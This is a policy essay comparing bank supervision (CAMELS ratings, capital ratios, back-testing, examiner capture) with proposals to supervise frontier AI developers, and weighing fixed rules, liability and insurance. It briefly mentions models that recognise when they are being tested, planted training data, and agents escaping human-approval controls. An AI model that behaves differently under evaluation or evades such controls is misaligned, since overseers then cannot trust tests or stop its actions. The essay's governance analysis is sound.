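Eisenbach, Haughwout and four colleagues, all then economists or managers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, describe how the bank supervises financial companies in *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (2017). In early 2016 the New York Fed supervised 12 of the 16 companies that the Federal Reserve considered most important to the financial system, and each of the 12 had its own team. In 2014 the teams averaged the equivalent of 12 full-time staff, and about nine specialists in particular risks, such as credit or liquidity, worked alongside each team.

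Some team members follow the firm's earnings, capital and liquidity. Others learn how each business line makes money, or study how the firm governs itself, pays its staff and plans for its failure. They meet managers from the chief executive down and read the internal reports that managers and directors receive. In open-ended meetings they ask how a manager became comfortable with a decision and what analysis supported it. They often ask several people the same question, because inconsistent answers can point to a problem.

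If something worries bank examiners, they may request extra data, check a sample of transactions against the firm's own policies, or open a formal examination with a written scope and a report. In a "horizontal" examination, a team studies one topic at several firms at once. In 2014, New York Fed staff spent more time on cross-firm work, which includes the annual stress tests, than on formal examinations of single firms. Examiners tell the firm in writing what it must correct and follow up until it has done so. Their measures range from an informal observation to a public order to stop a practice. The Federal Reserve leaves risk management to the firm and concentrates on whether the firm does it well.

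American examiners summarize their conclusions about a bank in a rating called CAMELS, after the initials of its six components. They grade each component, and the bank as a whole, from 1 (best) to 5. According to Morgan Lewis' *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated* (2026), the system covers more than 8,500 institutions and the grades are highly confidential.

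| Component | What the figures show | What the examiner has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Capital adequacy | Capital and leverage ratios | Whether the cushion suits this bank's risks and plans |
| Asset quality | Overdue loans, past losses | Whether lending standards are slipping before losses appear |
| Management | Very little directly | Board oversight, pay policies, audit and internal controls |
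| Earnings | Profit and its trend | Whether the profit will last |
| Liquidity | Liquidity ratios | Whether the bank's funding plans would work in a run |
| Sensitivity to market risk | Estimated losses if interest rates or prices move | Whether the assumptions behind the estimates are sound |

Bank Director's *Examiners Will Dial Back on Management in Ratings Revamp* lists what examiners assess under Management, the component that depends least on calculation. Examiners give Management special consideration when they set the overall grade, which is not an average of the six components. Orrick's *FFIEC proposes revisions to interagency bank rating system* (2026) reports that the agencies proposed in May 2026 to end this special consideration.

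Computer security is the closest parallel in banking to the problem an AI supervisor would face, because examiners grade it without an equivalent of the capital ratio. In *Evolving Bank Supervision*, a speech he gave as acting head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), Hsu (2024) reports that 33% of the large banks his agency supervised had a grade of 3 or worse for information technology, compared with 3% of community banks. He credits years of pressure from examiners for part of the banks' resilience in 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airlines and other industries. But Hsu was defending his own agency, and nobody can observe how the banks would have fared without that pressure.

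Better evidence comes from *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* by Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, who also worked at the New York Fed. They compared banks that rank among the largest in their Federal Reserve district, and so get more of the examiners' attention, with similar banks that rank lower in other districts. The banks that got more attention had safer loans and less volatile results, and suffered less in industry downturns, without growing more slowly or earning less. All these banks also had to meet capital rules, though, so the study is evidence that judgement adds something to ratios but cannot show that it works without them.

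### Why frontier AI might qualify

Peter Wills made the GovAI case for supervising developers in his 2025 article *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*. He would allow supervision only where no other kind of regulation can achieve the goal, where the goal matters more than the risk of giving officials discretion, and where supervision could succeed. He believes frontier AI meets these conditions. Rigid rules would soon be out of date because the technology changes so quickly, and they might hold back useful work for no reason because many of the gravest risks are still speculative. Supervisors could instead watch, build expertise and wait until the evidence justified stronger measures.

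A statute would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computation, unless the developer submitted to supervision. Officials would begin with regular reports and help spread safety practices from one developer to another. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes to a system or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. They would also learn about new capabilities inside a company before the public did. By contrast, the officials who imposed the June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI had discretion but no standing team that knew the companies.

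Michael Bennett, in an essay on LessWrong, builds on Wills and argues for officials who monitor one developer continuously. This kind of supervision exists in full only in banking and nuclear power, and Bennett traces it to conditions that AI shares. Firms have an incentive to satisfy the letter of a reporting rule and ignore its purpose, outsiders find them hard to understand, and safety can deteriorate between scheduled inspections. In AI, he expects the most serious dangers to arise during development, when a company uses its newest models for its own research. Accidents could do enough damage to justify the expense of supervision, and there are only three to six American companies at the frontier, compared with 54 nuclear plants. He admits a weakness in his argument, which is that politics and public fear of nuclear accidents may explain the existing regimes as well as good design does.

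Bennett also concedes that AI lacks the agreed measures of risk that banking and nuclear power have. Banks use Value at Risk, an estimate of the loss that a trading portfolio should exceed only on a small share of days. Nuclear regulators use core damage frequency, the expected number of core-damaging accidents per year of reactor operation. He thinks AI's lack of such measures, if anything, strengthens the case for flexible supervision over fixed rules.

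This is persuasive as an argument against detailed rules. A legislator who caps a model's score on some test has to choose the test and the cap in advance, whereas an examiner can decide case by case which evidence matters. A statute could instead state a broad principle, such as the example in *From Principles to Rules* that AI systems should be safe and secure, but an examiner would still have to judge whether a developer had met it.

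Bank supervision also began long before its modern ratios. The OCC has supervised banks for more than 160 years, and for most of that time American examiners had no internationally agreed capital ratio. They did, however, have balance sheets in dollars and many failed banks to learn from, including thousands in the early 1930s.

Supervision could also help produce the missing measures. Eisenbach and colleagues explain that examiners' knowledge of industry practice informs later regulations. An AI supervisor who had seen every large developer's internal records would know which of their measurements were similar enough to standardise, which nobody outside the companies can currently tell.

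### Examining the firm

A developer can be dangerous even if each of its models passes every test. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, therefore argue that the law should cover large developers as companies. A company might let a foreign government steal an algorithm that makes powerful models easier to build. It might hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish an internal body meant to prevent such failures. Two models can also be riskier together than apart, for example if a capable agent that knows no dangerous biology can use a weaker model that does. An examiner who reviewed the company's security, hiring and governance might notice these problems.

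Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that AI developers are more like banks than drug makers. Once a company has made and shipped a drug, nothing it does will normally make that drug riskier, so regulators can concentrate on the product. But a failure in a bank's processes can turn a safe financial product into a risky one overnight. A widely used AI system resembles the financial product because attackers keep finding new ways around its safeguards, and its safety depends on how the developer responds.

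Ball and Ramakrishnan's illustrative law would apply to any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Spending changes more slowly than training methods and is easier for officials to track. A law that applied only to models with dangerous properties would also give developers a reason not to look for those properties. To stop a company from avoiding the law by splitting its spending among subsidiaries, Ball and Ramakrishnan point to the tests for common control in banking law. They have no good answer if dangerous capabilities spread to many smaller companies, though they expect the leading developers to need special attention even then.

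None of this commits them to resident examiners. They consider duties ranging from disclosure to the kind of constant oversight nuclear plants receive, and endorse none in particular. Their argument supports examining the whole firm but leaves open how much discretion supervisors should have.

### What an AI examiner would inspect

Bennett thinks supervisors should see any evidence that the company's own safety team relies on, or should rely on, and should have more access to evidence that matters more to the safety argument. This would include logs of the model's outputs, with customers' identities removed, and records of its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Examiners would also test "helpful-only" versions, which are not trained to refuse harmful requests and so show what the model could do if its safeguards failed. They might need access to the model's internals,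 and occasionally to its training data, for example to check whether somebody had planted malicious material there.

Bennett would leave out training algorithms, which are commercially sensitive and, he thinks, of little interest to supervisors. If Ball and Ramakrishnan are right about theft, examiners would still have to check how well the company guards them. Examiners could do most of their work remotely, as British bank supervisors do. Tests that need access to a model's internals should probably take place at the company's offices, so that there is no second copy of the model to steal.

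An examiner would start with the company's procedures and go deeper where something looked odd. Suppose an internal test found a new model much worse at exploiting software flaws than its predecessor. The examiner would ask who ran the test, how long they had and whether any colleague objected, and could then try to repeat the test. Software could scan far more logs than people can read. But Yadav's *Futurizing Bank Supervision* cites studies of financial markets that replaced floor traders with electronic trading and lost some of the contextual information people used to pick up. An automated supervisor might miss the same kind of information.

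Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) has published a fictional account of how supervision by judgement might work at a company called Unicorn AI. A resident team of 10 to 12 examiners sees internal test results, threshold assessments and records of who raised which concern with whom. From daily contact, the lead examiner would know that an evaluation now takes two weeks instead of six, and would ask why. Each quarter the team also makes its own estimate of how far the company has automated its research, which officials can compare with the company's confidential filing.

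The decisive discovery in the story, however, comes from a separate federal team. It runs cyber tests with its own tools and finds that the model crosses a threshold it had narrowly missed in Unicorn's tests. The lead examiner sends a letter giving the company seven days to respond, and the company halts internal use of the model because its own published framework requires it. The examiner can rely on a test result and a written limit, so a case in which every test came back clean and the examiner was still uneasy would be a better test of judgement.

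### Whether having no metric favours discretion

Bennett overlooks the record that a shared number leaves, which can expose lenient officials as well as arbitrary ones. If a bank with a capital ratio of 5% gets the same grade for capital as a similar bank at 12%, the examiner's superiors can ask why. If a bank with a good rating fails, they have grounds to ask whether the rating was wrong. An examiner who had grown too friendly with an AI developer would report that its controls were adequate, but so would an honest examiner at a well-run developer, and before an accident few outsiders could tell which report to trust.

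Confidentiality adds to the difficulty. Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog, acknowledges that supervisors rely heavily on banks' confidential information and that many supervisory actions are also confidential. Firms share more information when they trust officials to keep it private. But the public then has to judge bank supervision largely by published figures and failures, and it would have few of either for AI.

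Examiners also depend on information that the firm has selected. The New York teams receive so many internal reports that they concentrate on what has changed. Bennett accepts that AI supervisors would have to use summaries prepared by the companies, and that employees with something to hide can always talk in person instead of in writing. He replies that companies have reason to cooperate with officials they will keep meeting, since suspicion brings deeper investigation, and that any other kind of regulator would see even less. That is a good reason to prefer supervision to periodic audits, but supervisors would still need an outside check. A developer that leaves an alarming transcript out of a summary may never have to report it, whereas a bank that hides bad loans will usually have to report the losses eventually.

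AI supervision would start without a corps of examiners as well prepared as those in banking. Commissioning an OCC examiner can take five years or more, and examiners in charge of large banks average 29 years at the agency. Hsu lists fluency with numbers, "especially ratios", among the skills of a good examiner. But he adds that the ability to learn matters more than experience in times of rapid change, which would favour a new agency with the right recruits.

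Judged by Wills's conditions, the lack of a metric is therefore an argument both for and against discretion. It makes fixed rules less likely to work, but it also gives supervisors less to base their judgements on and makes misuse of discretion harder to detect. Discretion is still defensible if other safeguards can provide some of the checks that a ratio would have provided.

### Remedies for capture

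Supervisors are captured when they come to serve the firms they oversee. Bennett distinguishes material capture, driven for example by the hope of a better-paid job at the firm, from cultural capture, in which officials absorb the outlook of people they see every day. He thinks supervision tends to worsen capture more than other forms of regulation do. AI developers can pay far more than the government and know much more about the technology, so both forms are likely.

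Wills lists several remedies, most of them already used in banking. Supervisors can rotate between firms, work away from the firms' offices, and wait several years before taking a job at a firm they supervised. Agencies can examine the same issue at several firms, divide responsibility between overlapping supervisors, and have outsiders review examiners' work. They can also hire people with different views and appoint a devil's advocate. New York team leaders stayed with the most important firms for an average of about 2.3 years, well under the Federal Reserve's five-year limit. Their teams spent about 55% of their hours on site in 2014, down from roughly 90% earlier, a change partly meant to protect their independence.

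Rotation and waiting periods don't require a metric, but they would have greater drawbacks in AI than in banking. With only a few companies to rotate among, examiners would soon run out of new ones, and they would lose some of the detailed knowledge that makes dedicated supervision worthwhile with each move. A talented researcher may refuse a government post that bars them from working at any frontier developer for years afterwards.

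Supervisors can partly make up for the missing metric by comparing firms. A single team could ask every developer how long it tested its latest model, how often managers overruled a safety objection, and how quickly staff noticed an agent that had exceeded its permissions. If one developer came last on all three and its resident examiner had reported no concerns, the examiner would have to explain why. But this method only ranks developers against one another, so it would not reveal a weakness they all shared.

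Peer review could test the examiners. Two teams could read the same records without conferring and write down what they would make the developer change. If they often disagreed, the outcome of an examination would depend on which team did it. Agreement would be less informative, because both teams might share the same mistaken assumptions.

### When examiners see the problem and do not act

Hughes rightly concedes that bank supervisors have sometimes seen a danger and failed to act. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on derivatives trades in its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's surplus deposits. The Federal Reserve's inspector general reported in 2014 that the New York Fed had identified risks in that office years earlier. A team comparing several banks had recommended a full examination of the office in 2009, and the New York examiners had planned one for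 2010, but neither took place.

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's own review, published the following month, found that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew, and had not made it fix known problems quickly enough. When it failed, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks, and officials were still drafting an enforcement agreement they had begun the year before. The review partly blamed a policy shift towards less assertive supervision. California's banking department also supervised the bank, but this overlap did not prevent the failure.

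In both cases examiners were right that something needed attention, but they had no deadline to act. Delay would probably matter more in AI, since a developer may have trained and deployed a more capable model by the time officials finish their letter. The seven-day deadline in ARI's story would partly address this, but the examiner would still decide what counts as a weakness. The seven days would also start only once the finding was in writing, so an examiner who wanted to avoid a confrontation could leave it unwritten.

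Hsu offers one explanation for such reluctance. The public notices supervision mostly when something goes wrong, and the criticism that follows makes examiners cautious. He experienced this himself, having supervised investment banks at the Securities and Exchange Commission before the 2008 crisis. Examiners under that pressure fall back on approved checklists, which give every item equal weight and distract from the largest risks. An AI supervisor would face the same pressure after its first serious incident, with little evidence of which checklist items mattered most.

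## The case for fixed rules, liability and insurance instead

Without an agreed scale of danger, an official deciding whether to order a company to change its product has little but personal opinion to go on. Opponents of supervision think that is a good reason to withhold the power to give such orders. They prefer measures that do not require an official to judge how dangerous a model is: legislators would require or forbid specific acts, courts would make companies pay for the harm they cause, and companies would have to insure against those payments.

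### Three objections to discretion

The rule-of-law objection to supervisory discretion is that people should be able to know what the law requires before they act, and to contest an accusation before an independent judge. A bank can calculate whether its capital ratio is above 7%, but not whether an examiner will find its risk management adequate. Suppose an AI examiner tells a developer that two weeks of testing is too short. The developer tests for four weeks, but only the examiner knows whether that is enough, and the next examiner may want six. The developer could sue, but it will need the same office's goodwill for its next model, so it will probably comply.

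American Action Forum, a think tank, sees this happening in banking, where it describes the "matters requiring attention" (MRAs) that examiners send to banks as informal messages that often work as orders. The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), which coordinates American bank supervisors, analysed CAMELS grades from 2000 to 2025. Its results suggest that Management, the least numerical component, influenced the overall grade more than any other, particularly in recent years. The council's notice in the Federal Register (2026) cites research by Kupiec and colleagues, who found much slower loan growth at downgraded banks. A grade that rests partly on opinion can therefore reduce a bank's lending.

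An official pass can also mislead the public. If a federal office examines a model and allows its sale, customers will probably conclude that the model is safe, even though the examiners know only that they found no problems using unvalidated methods. Investors made a similar mistake with the top credit ratings on mortgage securities before 2008. Banking mostly avoids this problem because CAMELS grades are secret and deposit insurance means most customers don't need to know them. Neither protection would apply to the tests in Hassabis's plan. Officials could publish what they tested and for how long instead of a verdict, but allowing the release would still imply that the model had passed.

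Finally, vague standards tend to take their content from the companies that officials talk to most. A developer with a hundred compliance lawyers can explain why its own practice is sensible, and a start-up then has to copy it. In the opinion column *AI Has a Frankenstein Dilemma*, Webster (2026) asks why the creators of AI want Washington to write rules for their labs, and why their plan benefits the frontrunners. There is little evidence for this suspicion. Large companies also lobby over statutes, and most of the 2026 proposals would spare small developers. But statutes are public, while an understanding between a company and its examiner may never be written down.

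### How American agencies have restricted bank examiners

Bank agencies have lately accepted much of this criticism. In October 2025 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, proposed a definition of "unsafe or unsound practice". Congress never defined the phrase, though many enforcement orders against banks depend on it. In November the Federal Reserve (2025) issued principles directing its examiners towards "material financial risks". Bloomberg Law's *FDIC Tells Staff to Narrow Bank Examinations Ahead of Final Rule* reports that in December, before its rule was final, the FDIC sent examiners a memo telling them to restructure or close findings that did not match the new focus.

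The final rule, which took effect on 2 November 2026, separates three kinds of finding. The Federal Reserve did not join it but adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026).

| Finding | What the examiner must show | What the bank must do |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe or unsound practice | The bank departed from generally accepted standards of prudent operation, and this has materially harmed its finances, or is likely to do so or to present a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund | Face possible enforcement orders and fines |
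| Matter requiring attention | The same imprudence, where such harm "could reasonably be expected" in foreseeable conditions or has already happened; or an actual breach of banking law | Correct the problem |
| Supervisory observation | A weakness that falls short of both | Nothing |

The agencies considered putting numbers into these tests and refused. They had asked for comments on defining "likely" as a minimum percentage, such as 10% or 51%, but replied that nobody can quantify the probability of future events with precision (Federal Register, 2026). They also declined to define "material" as, for example, a given fall in the capital ratio, or to list the standards of prudent operation. Examiners must instead rely on "objective facts and sound reasoning", and the National Law Review's *OCC and FDIC Finalize Rules to Refocus Bank Supervision* (2026) notes that the key terms all remain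 subject to judgement. The reform was meant to constrain examiners, and banking has a century of loss records, but examiners still make the central estimate.

The CAMELS revisions follow the same approach. Under the May 2026 proposal, weak risk management would generally earn a Management grade of 3 or worse only if it resulted in material financial risk. Examiners could go beyond the listed factors only in exceptional circumstances or when business practices change, and would have to explain why. The proposal also dropped a bank's responsiveness to its auditors and supervisors from the list, although unresolved findings had piled up at Silicon Valley Bank before it failed. Banks, credit unions and supervisors all complained that "material financial risk" is legally ambiguous (Campbell, 2026, *Undefined 'material financial risk' in CAMELS rule draws fire*). The FFIEC (2026) announced final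 revisions on 4 December and recommended that its members adopt them. The OCC will first issue its own proposal and keep the old system until then (Newsroom America, 2026, *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System*).

Critics think the agencies will now act too late. Some commenters argued that examiners who must wait until harm is likely will often be unable to prevent it, and will miss improbable but severe dangers. One commenter called financial materiality a lagging indicator, according to Morgan Lewis. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor and its former head of supervision, warned in November 2025 that focusing only on material financial risk could stop examiners from addressing emerging risks, as Orrick (2025) reports. In a June 2026 speech published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), he compared regulation to insurance and feared that "we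 are becoming underinsured". Staffing is also falling, and MNI's *Fed's Oversight Cuts Present Risks To America-Barr* reports a planned 30% cut in the Federal Reserve's supervision division by the end of 2026.

The agencies reply that an MRA requires a lower probability of harm than an enforcement order. They argue that throughout 2022 examiners could have called a large rise in interest rates reasonably foreseeable and issued an MRA to a bank as exposed as Silicon Valley Bank. That is plausible, though easier to say in hindsight. The FFIEC's notice makes a more awkward admission, citing research by Correia and colleagues (2025) that found the existing grades had been more informative about bank failures than balance-sheet figures alone. Examiners' discretion may therefore produce useful information even if it is unfair to banks.

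An AI agency could not copy the new test directly. The rule defines harm as losses or other damage to a bank's capital, asset quality, earnings, liquidity or sensitivity to market risk, all of which have established measures. "Material safety risk" at an AI developer would have no comparable list of measurable harms. The test also covers only harm to the bank itself. One commenter pointed out that a large bank can cause or spread a problem without suffering much from it, and the agencies replied that systemic risk lay outside the rule. The same limit in an AI rule would exclude most of the harm that matters, since the victims would mainly be outsiders.

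### Conduct rules that an inspector can check

Opponents of discretion can avoid the problem of defining danger by regulating what a company does. A conduct rule names an act, and an inspector can tell from records whether the company performed it. One candidate is a rule that a human must authorise every consequential action by an AI agent. It would work as follows:

1. The law lists the actions, such as paying out more than $10,000, deleting stored data or changing software that customers use.
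2. Before an agent takes one of them, the system stops and shows a named employee what the agent is about to do.
3. The employee approves or refuses, and the system records the name, the time and the information shown, in a log that the company cannot alter.
4. An inspector draws a sample of completed actions from a separate source, such as bank statements, and looks for the matching approvals.
5. The company pays a fixed penalty for each one missing.

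If the inspector samples 400 payments and finds no approval for six, the company has broken the rule six times. The company and a court can both check that count, and nobody has to estimate what the agent might have done. From January 2027, the FDIC's consumer-protection examinations will similarly concentrate on breaches of law and the resulting harm, according to the National Law Review's *FDIC Shifts Consumer Compliance Exams Toward Legal Violations and Consumer Harm* (2026). A violation will count as highly severe when the bank owes its customers more than $50,000 in total, up from $10,000, a threshold the FDIC could set because the harm is already measured in dollars.

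The same precision makes it easy to satisfy the rule without achieving its purpose. An employee who approves 300 requests an hour is probably not reading them. A company could also divide a $30,000 payment into four. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and Congress had to make it a crime to split them up to avoid the report. Legislators could add a rule against splitting payments and a limit on approvals per hour, but each addition addresses only a known trick. An agent that has escaped its controls will not ask for approval at all. Conduct rules are therefore best suited to known failures in ordinary use, and much weaker against the unforeseen dangers that led Wills to favour supervision.

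### Liability after harm

Liability covers harms that no legislator foresaw. Under negligence law, an injured person has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which expressly covers software, imposes strict liability for defective products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate directive on AI liability in 2025.

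The attraction of liability is that the company estimates whether a precaution is worth its cost. Suppose extra testing costs $10 million and would cut the chance of a $2 billion accident from 2% to 1%. The testing reduces expected losses by $20 million, so a company that expects to pay for the accident will do the testing without an official asking. The company also knows more about its model than an examiner would.

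This reasoning fails if the company could not pay for the harm it caused. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion could cause $1 trillion of harm, and a precaution would cut the yearly chance from 0.2% to 0.1%. The precaution is worth $1 billion a year to society. But the developer can lose only what it has, so the precaution is worth only 0.1% of $50 billion, or $50 million, to its shareholders. They would refuse it if it cost $60 million. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. Victims may also be unable to prove which model helped an attacker, or whether the attacker needed it.

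In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts award punitive damages in smaller accidents that a company can afford, to reflect the far larger harm it had risked. A developer whose agent caused $5 million of damage, in a way that might have ended in catastrophe, would pay for that possibility too. This would restore the incentive to prevent catastrophe, but a jury would have to estimate the risk, which liability was supposed to make unnecessary. If the jury thought the developer had run a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion loss, the extra damages would be $100 million on the simplest calculation. At 1 in 1,000, they would be $1 billion.

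### The insurance premium as a candidate number

Compulsory insurance could supply an estimate from people who lose money when they are wrong. In outline, an insurer sets its price like this:

*premium = (probability of a claim × average claim) + expenses + return on the insurer's capital*

An insurer that sees a 1% chance each year of a $200 million claim against a developer has an expected claim of $2 million a year, and might charge $3 million. If a rival developer pays $6 million for the same cover, a supervisor learns that an insurer with money at stake considers the rival riskier. Supervisors could compare premiums across companies, and insurers would revise them every year. Insurance has to be compulsory for this to work, since otherwise the riskiest developers could go without.

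So far insurers have offered narrow cover and tried to exclude the rest. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla and underwriters at Lloyd's of London launched a policy that pays when an AI tool performs worse than expected. That November the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered optional clauses excluding generative AI from general liability cover since January 2026. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources thought that figure too high. Even $300 million is a fifth of the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to pay to settle one copyright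 case with authors.

Insurers' caution is understandable, because insurance depends on customers not all having losses at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses that use AI agents, each with a 1% chance a year of a $10 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects to pay $100 million a year and will almost never pay more than $200 million. If all 1,000 use the same model and it fails everywhere at once, the expected payment is still $100 million, but the insurer has a 1% chance each year of paying $10 billion.

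Suppose investors want 10% a year on the money the insurer keeps ready. In the independent case, the insurer must collect $100 million in premiums for claims and $20 million for investors, or $120,000 from each customer. In the correlated case, it must collect $1.1 billion, or $1.1 million from each. Each customer is equally likely to suffer a loss in both cases but pays about nine times as much in the second. A supervisor who saw the premium rise could not tell whether agents had become more dangerous or more businesses had chosen the same supplier.

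Premiums are even less informative about the risk of catastrophes. An insurer that has limited its cover to $300 million pays the same for a $300 million accident as for a $300 billion one, so it has no reason to find out which is more likely. Removing the limit would not help, because insurers could not cover the largest losses. All American property and casualty insurers together had roughly $1.1 trillion of capital at the end of 2024, about 7% of Friedman's figure for the cost of Covid-19. Premiums for AI developers would therefore mostly reflect the risk of lawsuits over copyright and faulty advice.

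The United States has dealt with a similar gap in nuclear power since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each plant operator buys $500 million of private insurance, and all operators share the damages above that, up to about $16 billion in total. Each reactor's maximum share is the same however well its operator runs it, so the scheme compensates victims but does not show which plants are dangerous.

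Compulsory insurance could still improve safety if insurers inspected developers and made cover conditional on precautions. The inspectors would exercise judgement much as examiners do, but a developer could switch insurers. Opponents of official discretion see this freedom to switch as protection against unfair treatment. Supporters of supervision can fairly reply that developers would look for the least demanding inspector.

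### Where the three positions part

The disagreement comes down to four questions, on which each position needs a different answer.

| Question | Build the numbers | Rely on examiners | Fixed rules, liability and insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have bank ratios earned their authority? | Yes, well enough to justify a rough AI equivalent | Partly, since examiners add what ratios miss | If they have, loss records and shareholders' money explain it, and AI oversight has neither |
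| Can anyone state AI risk as a probability of loss? | Roughly, and the estimates will improve with use | Not yet, so officials must decide without it | No official can, so companies, courts and insurers should bear the cost of guessing wrong |
| Can evaluations, incident rates and safety cases stand in for a ratio? | Yes, once every developer computes them in the same way | As reasons to ask further questions | Only as tasks that a company must perform and publish, because a good result may prove little, for example when a model recognises that it is being tested |
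| What should follow from a bad result? | Restrictions fixed in advance | Whatever a trained official thinks the case requires | A penalty for breaking a stated rule, or damages after harm |

The second question affects the others most. An estimate good enough to trigger restrictions would also be good enough to price an insurance policy, at least for losses that insurers could afford to cover, so supporters of numerical thresholds and supporters of insurance would have little left to argue about. If no such estimate is possible, Mehta's thresholds and insurers' premiums both lose their basis. The remaining choice is between an official who might stop a harmless model for poor reasons and a court that can act only after a dangerous model has caused harm.

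## How well bank ratios have signalled danger

Bank capital ratios, which both sides of the argument about AI ratios treat as the standard to meet, do not directly measure a bank's risk of failure either. Tarullo explains this in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* by comparing banks with factories. An environmental agency can measure the soot leaving a chimney, but nobody could check whether a bank was obeying a rule to keep its risk of failure below 1%, so regulators set minimum levels of equity and liquidity instead. About 40 years of records show how well these substitutes have worked.

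### From five weights to banks' own models

American agencies at first treated minimum capital ratios as guidelines. A bank that fell below one got closer attention but had broken no rule. Binding minimums began in 1985, and the first Basel accord followed in 1988. It had only five risk weights, from zero to 100%, and Haldane and Madouros (2012), in *The dog and the frisbee*, recall that a bank could work out its ratio with pad and pen. (Haldane was then the Bank of England's director for financial stability.)

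The five risk weights left room for evasion. All loans to companies carried the same 100% weight, so a bank that replaced a loan to a solid manufacturer with one to a struggling retailer earned more interest and took more risk but reported the same ratio. Credit lines of up to a year needed no capital while longer ones did, and Tarullo describes how banks began to offer lines that lasted just under a year. Regulators had presumably chosen the zero weight based on a mix of shorter and longer lines, which no longer matched what banks were selling once they shifted towards the one-year limit.

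The Committee responded by measuring risk more finely. From 1996 banks could use their own models for trading risk, and Basel II, agreed in 2004, extended this to loans. The accord grew from 30 pages to 347. Regulators designed the models to produce lower requirements, hoping that banks would invest in better risk management, but this also gave banks a reason to report less risk. In *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights* (2012), Mariathasan and Merrouche looked for signs of manipulation in data from the 2007–10 crisis. In a version published in 2014, which covered 115 banks in 21 countries, they found that a bank's average risk weight was lower after supervisors approved its models. The effect was strongest at weakly capitalised banks. More accurate measurement could explain lower weights, but it less easily explains why the effect was strongest at the banks that most needed them.

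After the crisis, the Committee added the leverage ratio and the two liquidity ratios, and later a floor that limits how far a bank's models can reduce its risk-weighted assets.

### One set of loans, 32 answers

The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) compared how 32 international banking groups from 13 jurisdictions estimated the risk of the same hypothetical loans to governments, banks and large companies. Because the loans were identical, differences in the estimates came mainly from the methods of the banks and their supervisors. The Committee then calculated how far each group's methods would move a bank's capital ratio from 10%. The change was less than one percentage point for 22 of the 32 groups, and as much as two points in either direction at the extremes.

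Two points is a large gap. The example bank has equity of 5.2, so for the same loans, its risk-weighted assets would be 43 at a ratio of 12% and 65 at a ratio of 8%. The two-point figure is rough, because the Committee assumed that each group's results on the test loans would hold for all its loans of those kinds.

The banks ranked the borrowers similarly from safest to riskiest but gave them different probabilities of default and different losses after a default. Their risk weights varied least for companies and most for governments. According to the Basel Committee, one likely reason for the differences is that borrowers of this quality seldom default, which leaves little data for estimating the probability of default or the loss.

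AI evaluators might likewise agree on which of two models is more dangerous but disagree widely about how dangerous each one is. Supervisors could use a ranking to decide where to send examiners first, but a threshold requires agreement on the level of danger.

Bank ratios still carry some information despite the disagreement between banks. In a wider comparison of more than 100 banks, the Committee attributed up to three-quarters of the variation in credit risk weights to real differences in what the banks held.

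### Checking an estimate against outcomes

Trading losses, unlike government defaults, happen often enough to test a bank's Value at Risk, or VaR, within a year. A bank with a one-day 99% VaR of $10 million should lose more than $10 million on about one day in 100, or two or three times in a year of 250 trading days. The 1996 rules made banks count the days when losses exceeded VaR, a procedure called back-testing. The count put the bank's model in one of three zones, and the zone determined the multiplier used to turn VaR into a capital requirement.

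| Zone | Breaches in 250 days | Multiplier | Chance if the model is accurate | Chance if the true breach rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 3 | 89% | 44% |
| Yellow | 5–9 | 3.4–3.85 | 11% | 53% |
| Red | 10 or more | 4 | 0.03% | 3% |

Suppose the bank's ten-day VaR, which the capital rule used, averaged $100 million. The bank would have needed $300 million of capital against trading losses with four breaches and $365 million with seven. In the red zone, supervisors presumed that the model was faulty. Later Basel rules replaced VaR in the capital formula but kept the test and its zones.

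The last two columns assume that breaches on different days are independent. On that assumption, an accurate model lands in the yellow zone about one year in nine, so supervisors ask for an explanation before concluding that the model is wrong. A model whose losses exceed VaR twice as often as they should would still land in the green zone 44% of the time. The test therefore catches gross errors within a year but can miss moderate ones for longer.

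It also has weaknesses that more days of data would not fix. A loss of $11 million and a loss of $500 million each count as one breach. A model can pass for several calm years and then fail in a crisis. In 2008, several large banks had far more than ten breaches. A bank can also replace a model that gives unwelcome results. In January 2012, before its large losses came to light, JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office was exceeding its VaR limit and adopted a new model that roughly halved its VaR.

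Even so, the bank's estimate of its risk could be shown to be wrong within months. Daily VaR can be checked against about 250 outcomes a year, whereas an estimate that a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year can be checked against only one.

### Simple ratios against weighted ones

Haldane and Madouros recommend a cruder measure when data are scarce, because a complicated model fitted to a small sample tends to fit chance variation as if it were a real pattern. They cite a study of investment strategies in which splitting money equally between assets did better than the mathematically optimal portfolio unless the investor had more than 3,000 months of data, or about 250 years.

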